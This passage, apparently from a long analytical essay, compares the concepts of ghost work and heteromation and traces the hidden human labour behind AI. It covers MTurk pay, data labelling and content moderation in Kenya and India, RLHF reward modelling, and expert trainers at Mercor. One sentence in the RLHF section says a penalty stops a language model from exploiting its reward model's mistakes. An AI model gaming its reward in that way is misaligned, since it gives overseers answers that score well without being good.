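The workers in the logs had chosen to install the extension, and highly experienced workers may not have bothered. The logs also didn't record where anyone lived, and two dollars bought far more in India than in the United States. Still, for Americans at least, better sampling seems unlikely to support Gray and Suri's claim that experienced workers could match the hourly wages of ordinary service jobs. Joan had years of experience and earned little more than half the minimum wage. Gray and Suri's reader's guide describes the 4 percent who beat $7.25 as "skilled, practiced, and lucky". Luck may have mattered most, since half of that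 group had done 12 tasks or fewer.

### Anonymity as a shield

Gray and Suri call the anonymity of workers on MTurk and UHRS dehumanizing, because it can make requesters forget they are hiring people. But they also found that anonymity protected some workers from discrimination. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, was paralysed from the waist down in a road accident and spent at least a year looking for work before he turned to UHRS, where nobody could see his disability. Kumuda, who came from a lower Hindu caste, earned about $350 a month on MTurk, more than anyone else in her town.

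Irani is much less sympathetic to anonymity, which in her view let requesters think of themselves as innovators and of workers as part of the machinery. Both effects are plausible, since anonymity could help Lakshya get a task while giving his client a low opinion of whoever did it. But it didn't help him return to engineering. He spent almost 200 hours in one month on jobs such as sorting news stories and reviewing adult content, the kind of work that Irani says requesters considered menial.

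A platform could hide a worker's sex, caste or disability and still respond to their complaints, which would keep most of the protection and avoid most of the harm.

### Ghost work and heteromation compared

Both concepts apply to the same Uber ride. Ekbia and Nardi are interested in the driver, who is not strictly a ghost worker because his passenger can see him. Gray and Suri use the ride to draw attention to Ayesha, whose labour is both hidden and cheap and so fits either concept.

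Only heteromation covers unpaid users. Ghost work is paid, or at least workers expect pay, while Ekbia and Nardi also count people who write reviews or scan their own shopping. Amara is hard to classify because people could choose to caption videos as volunteers or for money. Carmela began by subtitling TED Talks for free, and later did similar work for pay. Ekbia and Nardi would count her unpaid captions as labour if somebody profits from them, but Gray and Suri's concept barely applies to her until her first payment. However, a well-paid accountant who secretly corrects tax returns for an "automatic" service would be doing ghost work but not heteromated labour, because nobody would be getting the labour cheaply.

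The accounts also differ about causes. Gray and Suri start from a technical gap, in which people must do what the software can't. Ekbia and Nardi emphasise the pursuit of profit and quote the philosopher George Caffentzis, who thought that capitalists want both to get rid of demanding workers and to exploit as many workers as possible. On that view, automation and cheap labour grow together because owners want both, whatever the software can do.

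The technical gap explains why a task exists, but not why it pays two dollars an hour. LeadGenius also needed people to do what software couldn't, yet it set a minimum wage and gave an automatic 8 percent rise to workers who reliably turned up for their shifts. Gray and Suri recognise this. They describe hiring temporary workers to avoid the obligations of employment as a strategy half a century old, and recount how Microsoft paid $97 million in 2000 to settle a case brought by some 8,000 "permatemps", long-term temporary workers who wanted the same benefits as permanent staff. Nemer and Sobral, who use the concepts of both heteromation and ghost work, argue that filling technical gaps is only part of the story and that global inequality sustains ghost work. That seems right, since a company can offer a few cents only if somebody is poor enough, or has few enough alternatives, to accept.

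Both accounts find that people want more than money, but they interpret this differently. For Ekbia and Nardi, rewards such as likes help to disguise the labour. Gray and Suri treat flexibility, new skills and independence as workers' own reasons, and say that even those short of cash saw the work as a choice. Gray and Suri's interviews fit their own interpretation better. Asra, for example, called her home her office, so she evidently saw tagging images as work.

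A worker's own reasons for taking the work can still benefit the company, though. If Asra accepts a low price because she likes working from home, Joan has to compete with that price to buy groceries. Not everybody felt they had a choice, either. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls turning to MTurk full-time in 2015, after an illness meant she needed to work from home. She writes that it offered flexibility "at a cost", and that she had "no meaningful choice" about the low pay.

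Gray and Suri are more hopeful than Ekbia and Nardi about making such work good. Their models are LeadGenius, which gave workers mentors and a route to permanent jobs, and Amara, which encouraged workers to collaborate. These examples show that decent conditions are possible, but only on a small scale, with Amara paying about 350 people a month. There is also a trade-off, because LeadGenius expected at least 20 hours a week, and many people had chosen on-demand work to avoid a fixed schedule. Ekbia and Nardi don't think automation is inherently harmful either. But in Irani's reading of their book, better design alone cannot make technology serve its users again, because the economic pressures that shaped it would remain.

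Gray and Suri therefore propose different remedies from Ekbia and Nardi. They want platforms to let workers collaborate and take their reputations with them when they move. They also want penalties for clients who don't pay, honest labelling of services that rely on people, and benefits that don't depend on a full-time job. At a bookshop event covered by Harvard Law School, Gray gave priority to universal healthcare. Ekbia and Nardi's larger proposals, such as taking food and housing out of the market, go well beyond platforms. Both sets of proposals include a universal basic income, which Gray and Suri offer as one possible form of safety net.

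For MTurk workers, penalties for non-payment would have done little to raise hourly pay, because requesters rejected few tasks. Clearer instructions, easier searching and a minimum price per task would probably have done more. Gray and Suri also propose a new legal definition of employment, but Bodie complains that they say little about it except that it shouldn't centre on full-time work. The details would matter, because a minimum wage that covered only the minutes spent on approved tasks would leave workers unpaid while they searched for the next one.

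## Data labelling and human feedback behind large AI models

Gray and Suri published *Ghost Work* three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The large language models behind chatbots learn mainly from text, such as web pages and books, that people wrote for other purposes. A model with only this training can continue a document but often makes a poor assistant, so developers pay people to improve it.

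Some workers help clean the text used to train large AI models. Developers collect enormous quantities of it, and some is false, violent or abusive. Software filters out part of this material, but *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, a 2026 article in the *Weizenbaum Journal*, points out that filters often miss subtler cases, which people have to judge. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI.

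Other workers write good replies to requests that a user might make, and the model learns to imitate these replies. Workers also rank several of the model's own replies from best to worst, which is usually quicker than writing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these rankings to train the model to give answers that people prefer.

### Turning rankings into a score

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Applicants took a test of how well they recognised harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups.

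The data for example answers covered about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a labeller will prefer A is the logistic function of the difference:

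$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 means about 73 percent, and a difference of 2 means about 88 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 5 has no meaning on its own.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Suppose response A scores one point more than response B, but the labeller prefers B. The model assigned that choice a probability of 27 percent. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, about 1.31, compared with 0.31 if the labeller had chosen A. Training therefore narrows or reverses the gap between the two scores.

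In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model imitates the contractors' judgement, so no labeller ranks these answers, and OpenAI can reuse the reward model without paying the contractors again.

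This small amount of labour had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Most of these labellers had also supplied the training data, but a separate group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If every comparison were equally contentious, about 84 percent of them would have preferred one answer in each, and 16 percent the other. A majority vote on MTurk discarded the minority's answer. A reward model can preserve some of the disagreement as a smaller difference in scores, but the final training still favours the higher-scoring answer, so users will rarely see what the 16 percent preferred. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to "a specific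 group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

### From rating answers to writing standards

Developers have since handed many comparisons to AI. In late 2022 Anthropic described "constitutional AI", in which a model compares answers according to written principles. People wrote the principles, and in the original version people still judged which answers were helpful.

The work left for people has changed too. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that training on ratings made chatbots good at sounding clever but still unreliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model learn by trial and error. Nobody has an equally simple test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals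 who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

One of them, given the pseudonym Katya, was a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of it. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. It led to Mercor, a company that sells training data, where an AI called Melvin interviewed her. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people on her project wrote sample requests, ideal answers and long lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. Managers referred to the company whose model the workers were training only as "the client".

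Katya liked the work and the pay. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, then cancelled it a few days later. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening. She accepted, attended an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing the contract, and worked until she had to sleep.

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. That is about three hours' pay at $45 an hour, so a high hourly rate doesn't necessarily mean a full-time income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the top rates at $150 an hour or more. Recruits include programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, as well as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers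 and recent graduates who can't find jobs.

Monitoring has also become a legal issue. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covers complaints by noyb, a European digital rights group, about how Scale AI's platform Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers.

### Pay in Kenya, India and elsewhere

Most people who label data earn far less than $150 an hour. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* presents surveys conducted in India and Kenya in 2022–23 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The surveys covered pieceworkers on platforms and employees of outsourcing firms, which hire data workers and sell their output to AI developers.

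| | Platform workers | Employees of outsourcing firms |
|---|---|---|
| India | $3.90 an hour | $2.20 an hour |
| Kenya | $1.10 an hour | $1.10 an hour |

The Indian figures are surprising because one would expect a formal job to pay better than piecework. Unpaid time could explain some of the difference if the platform figure leaves out the hours workers spend looking for tasks. But platform workers would have to be unpaid for about 44 percent of their time before their earnings fell to $2.20 an hour.

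A contract didn't guarantee much security either. Employers dismissed people arbitrarily or made unexplained deductions from their wages, and Kenyan contracts often lasted only as long as a client's project. More than half of the employees surveyed in India had no social security coverage. Workers in both countries averaged over 40 hours a week and often worked night shifts.

Content moderators had some of the hardest conditions. The items they reviewed might include videos of people being killed. Some moderators had to complete a task every 50 seconds, and at the Kenyan rate they would earn about one and a half cents per item. Moderators in Kenya reported insomnia and panic attacks, and confidentiality agreements could prevent them from seeing a doctor the company hadn't approved.

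These workers are often well educated. About 55 percent in India and up to half in Kenya had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 platform workers in Venezuela and found that over half had a degree and three-quarters relied on platforms as their main source of income. Even very low pay in dollars compared well with local wages during the country's economic crisis, but power cuts and old computers caused mistakes for which clients might refuse to pay. Of the 477 workers surveyed in Brazil, only about a third relied entirely on platforms for income. Almost two-thirds were women, many with children to look after.

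Workers have begun to organise. Content moderators launched a global union alliance in Nairobi. In the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, lists low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for work among data workers' complaints. Legal action can also threaten employers. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama is closing and selling its assets. Its closure may not improve conditions much if clients move their contracts to another firm.

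*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* proposes obligations for AI developers. A company that advertises a model as "trained in Kenya" would have to show that workers received a living wage, much as a fair trade label requires evidence about farmers. The article also recommends limits on exposure to traumatic material and mental health care for at least two years after a moderator leaves.

### What later writers mean by heteromation

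Nemer and Sobral apply heteromation mainly to paid workers on platforms such as MTurk and Appen, although they also mention unpaid labour. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* uses the term for automated systems' reliance on a large, often invisible workforce. Its examples are labellers, moderators, remote operators of self-driving cars and doctors who check diagnoses. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) still connects heteromation to capital accumulation but mentions only low-cost labour. These uses make heteromation hard to distinguish from ghost work.

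Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, use "ghost work" for the hidden labour behind AI and "heteromation" for consumers' unpaid activities, such as writing reviews. Ekbia and Nardi meant "heteromation" to cover both, so anyone who meets the term in a recent paper has to check which people it refers to.

In *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) considers both groups, including people who solve reCAPTCHA puzzles, talk to Amazon's Alexa or post photographs that Meta uses for training. His term "inconspicuous production" refers to the unnoticed part of any activity, including well-paid jobs. For example, a lawyer's appearance in court is conspicuous, but putting documents in a file is not. Casilli therefore doesn't have to classify whole occupations as visible or invisible, but his concept is even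 broader than heteromation.

Qin and Cheon focus on why companies hide workers. They draw on labour process theory, a Marxist tradition that studies how employers turn the hours they buy into profitable work, and argue that the motive is profit. Irani's account of crowdsourcing companies supports this argument, since those companies wanted the higher valuations of software firms. But Mercor and its competitors advertise their experts' CVs, because AI developers are paying for expertise. Developers can therefore see who the workers are, though people using the chatbot still can't. Profit could explain both choices, so the theory needs to specify when hiding workers is profitable.

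Hidden workers can also lose credit for their skills. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months with platform workers in Bangladesh, who learned from video tutorials and one another, sometimes on rented computers in internet cafés. Clients often made them sign confidentiality agreements or forbade them to include finished work in their portfolios, which makes it harder to use one job to get a better one. However, only 15 of the 34 participants labelled data, and many did web development or graphic design, so the findings apply as much to online freelancing as to AI.

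### Four people behind a chatbot

The original definitions give different answers for four people who might contribute to the same model.

| | Heteromation, 2014: the system needs them | Heteromation, 2017: someone profits from their cheap or free labour | Ghost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of a Kenyan outsourcing firm | During training | Yes | Probably |
| Pieceworker on a platform | During training | Yes | Yes |
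| Highly paid specialist | During training | No | Usually |
| Unpaid chatbot user | Only as one of many | Yes, if the company profits from their data | No |

It matters that labellers work during training, because the chatbot continues to answer questions after they have finished. PARO, the robotic seal, depends on a nurse or relative each time somebody uses it. If helping to make a product counted as heteromation, every factory-built car would be heteromated. The 2014 definition fits a self-driving car that calls a remote operator much better. A chatbot lies somewhere between these two kinds of car, because developers keep commissioning new data for later versions.

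The Kenyan employee, paid $1.10 an hour, easily fits the 2017 definition of heteromation. Ghost work fits slightly less well, since Gray and Suri were writing about on-demand jobs and this person may have a contract and regular shifts. But Gray's definition concerns working conditions, and a contract that ends with the client's project provides little job security. Both concepts describe the pieceworker best.

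The accounts differ in how well they fit highly paid specialists. Katya worked for an unnamed client on a project that disappeared without warning, which is ghost work even at $45 an hour. Heteromation is harder to apply because it depends on labour being cheap. If $150 an hour counts as cheap because the resulting model replaces thousands of professionals, then any wage is cheap whenever the employer makes enough money, and heteromation would cover most successful businesses. Labour process theory fits more easily, because in Marx's account exploitation depends on the employer keeping part of the value that workers create, whatever their pay.

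The term "ghost work" does not cover unpaid users. InstructGPT already relied on them. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, where a recurring notice told them that the company might use their data for training. They used at most 200 prompts per customer, so the dataset did not depend on any one person.

Whether these customers were working is debatable. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does the same thing whether or not the company keeps the conversation. Clicking a button to rate the answer is closer to labour, because it takes a little extra effort and mainly helps the developer. Casilli would count both as labour. The 2017 definition clearly covers the rating, but it covers the recipe request only if a by-product of someone's own activity can count as labour.

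Katya's second job involved both kinds of contributor. Mercor paid her to grade real conversations with a chatbot, many of which seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Gray and Suri's concept of ghost work draws attention to Katya, and the 2017 definition of heteromation to the learners.

### The last mile since large language models

According to Gray and Suri's paradox, attempts to eliminate human labour will keep generating tasks for people. Recent evidence shows that AI has taken over some tasks, including some of the simple work once done on MTurk and many comparisons of answers. Sama's liquidation is weaker evidence of automation than it may appear, because the company blamed lawsuits.

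Other labelling tasks now involve harder cases. *From Workers to Oracles* describes active learning, in which people label the examples that a model is unsure about. If a model can confidently sort 9,500 of 10,000 images, workers might see only the other 500. They would still be doing the last mile of the work, but with 95 percent fewer images to label.

The specialist market is the best evidence for the paradox. AI automated much of Katya's old job, and then a company paid her to define what doing that job well meant. But many data workers in India and Kenya already had technical degrees, which their tasks didn't require and their pay didn't reflect. Katya's second job, grading chatbot conversations for tone, was also much the same work that OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. It would therefore be misleading to say that the workforce has simply become more skilled.

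Casilli claims that the more AI is meant to automate, the more it depends on human data. Gray and Suri make a more cautious claim. Programming is at least a partial counterexample to Casilli's, because once people have written a test for a piece of code, a model can make thousands of attempts without anybody judging them. In other professions, AI could judge answers against written criteria, if it can apply them reliably. Each new field would still need experts at first, but each answer would need far fewer hours of human judgement.

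Qin and Cheon note that human work persists where automation fails or costs more than people do. The best-paid tasks may therefore be among the shortest-lived. An AI developer paying a specialist $150 an hour has a strong reason to automate the work, whereas software has to be extremely cheap to replace somebody who earns one and a half cents per item.

So far the cautious version of the paradox still holds for large language models, since they have created new kinds of work. Whether they have created more work than they removed is unknown. Mercor's 30,000 weekly workers and Outlier's 900,000 don't resolve this, because neither figure measures hours or accounts for jobs lost elsewhere. The new tasks also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. For example, a moderator in Nairobi whose contract ends can't easily move into AI training work that requires experience in investment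 banking.
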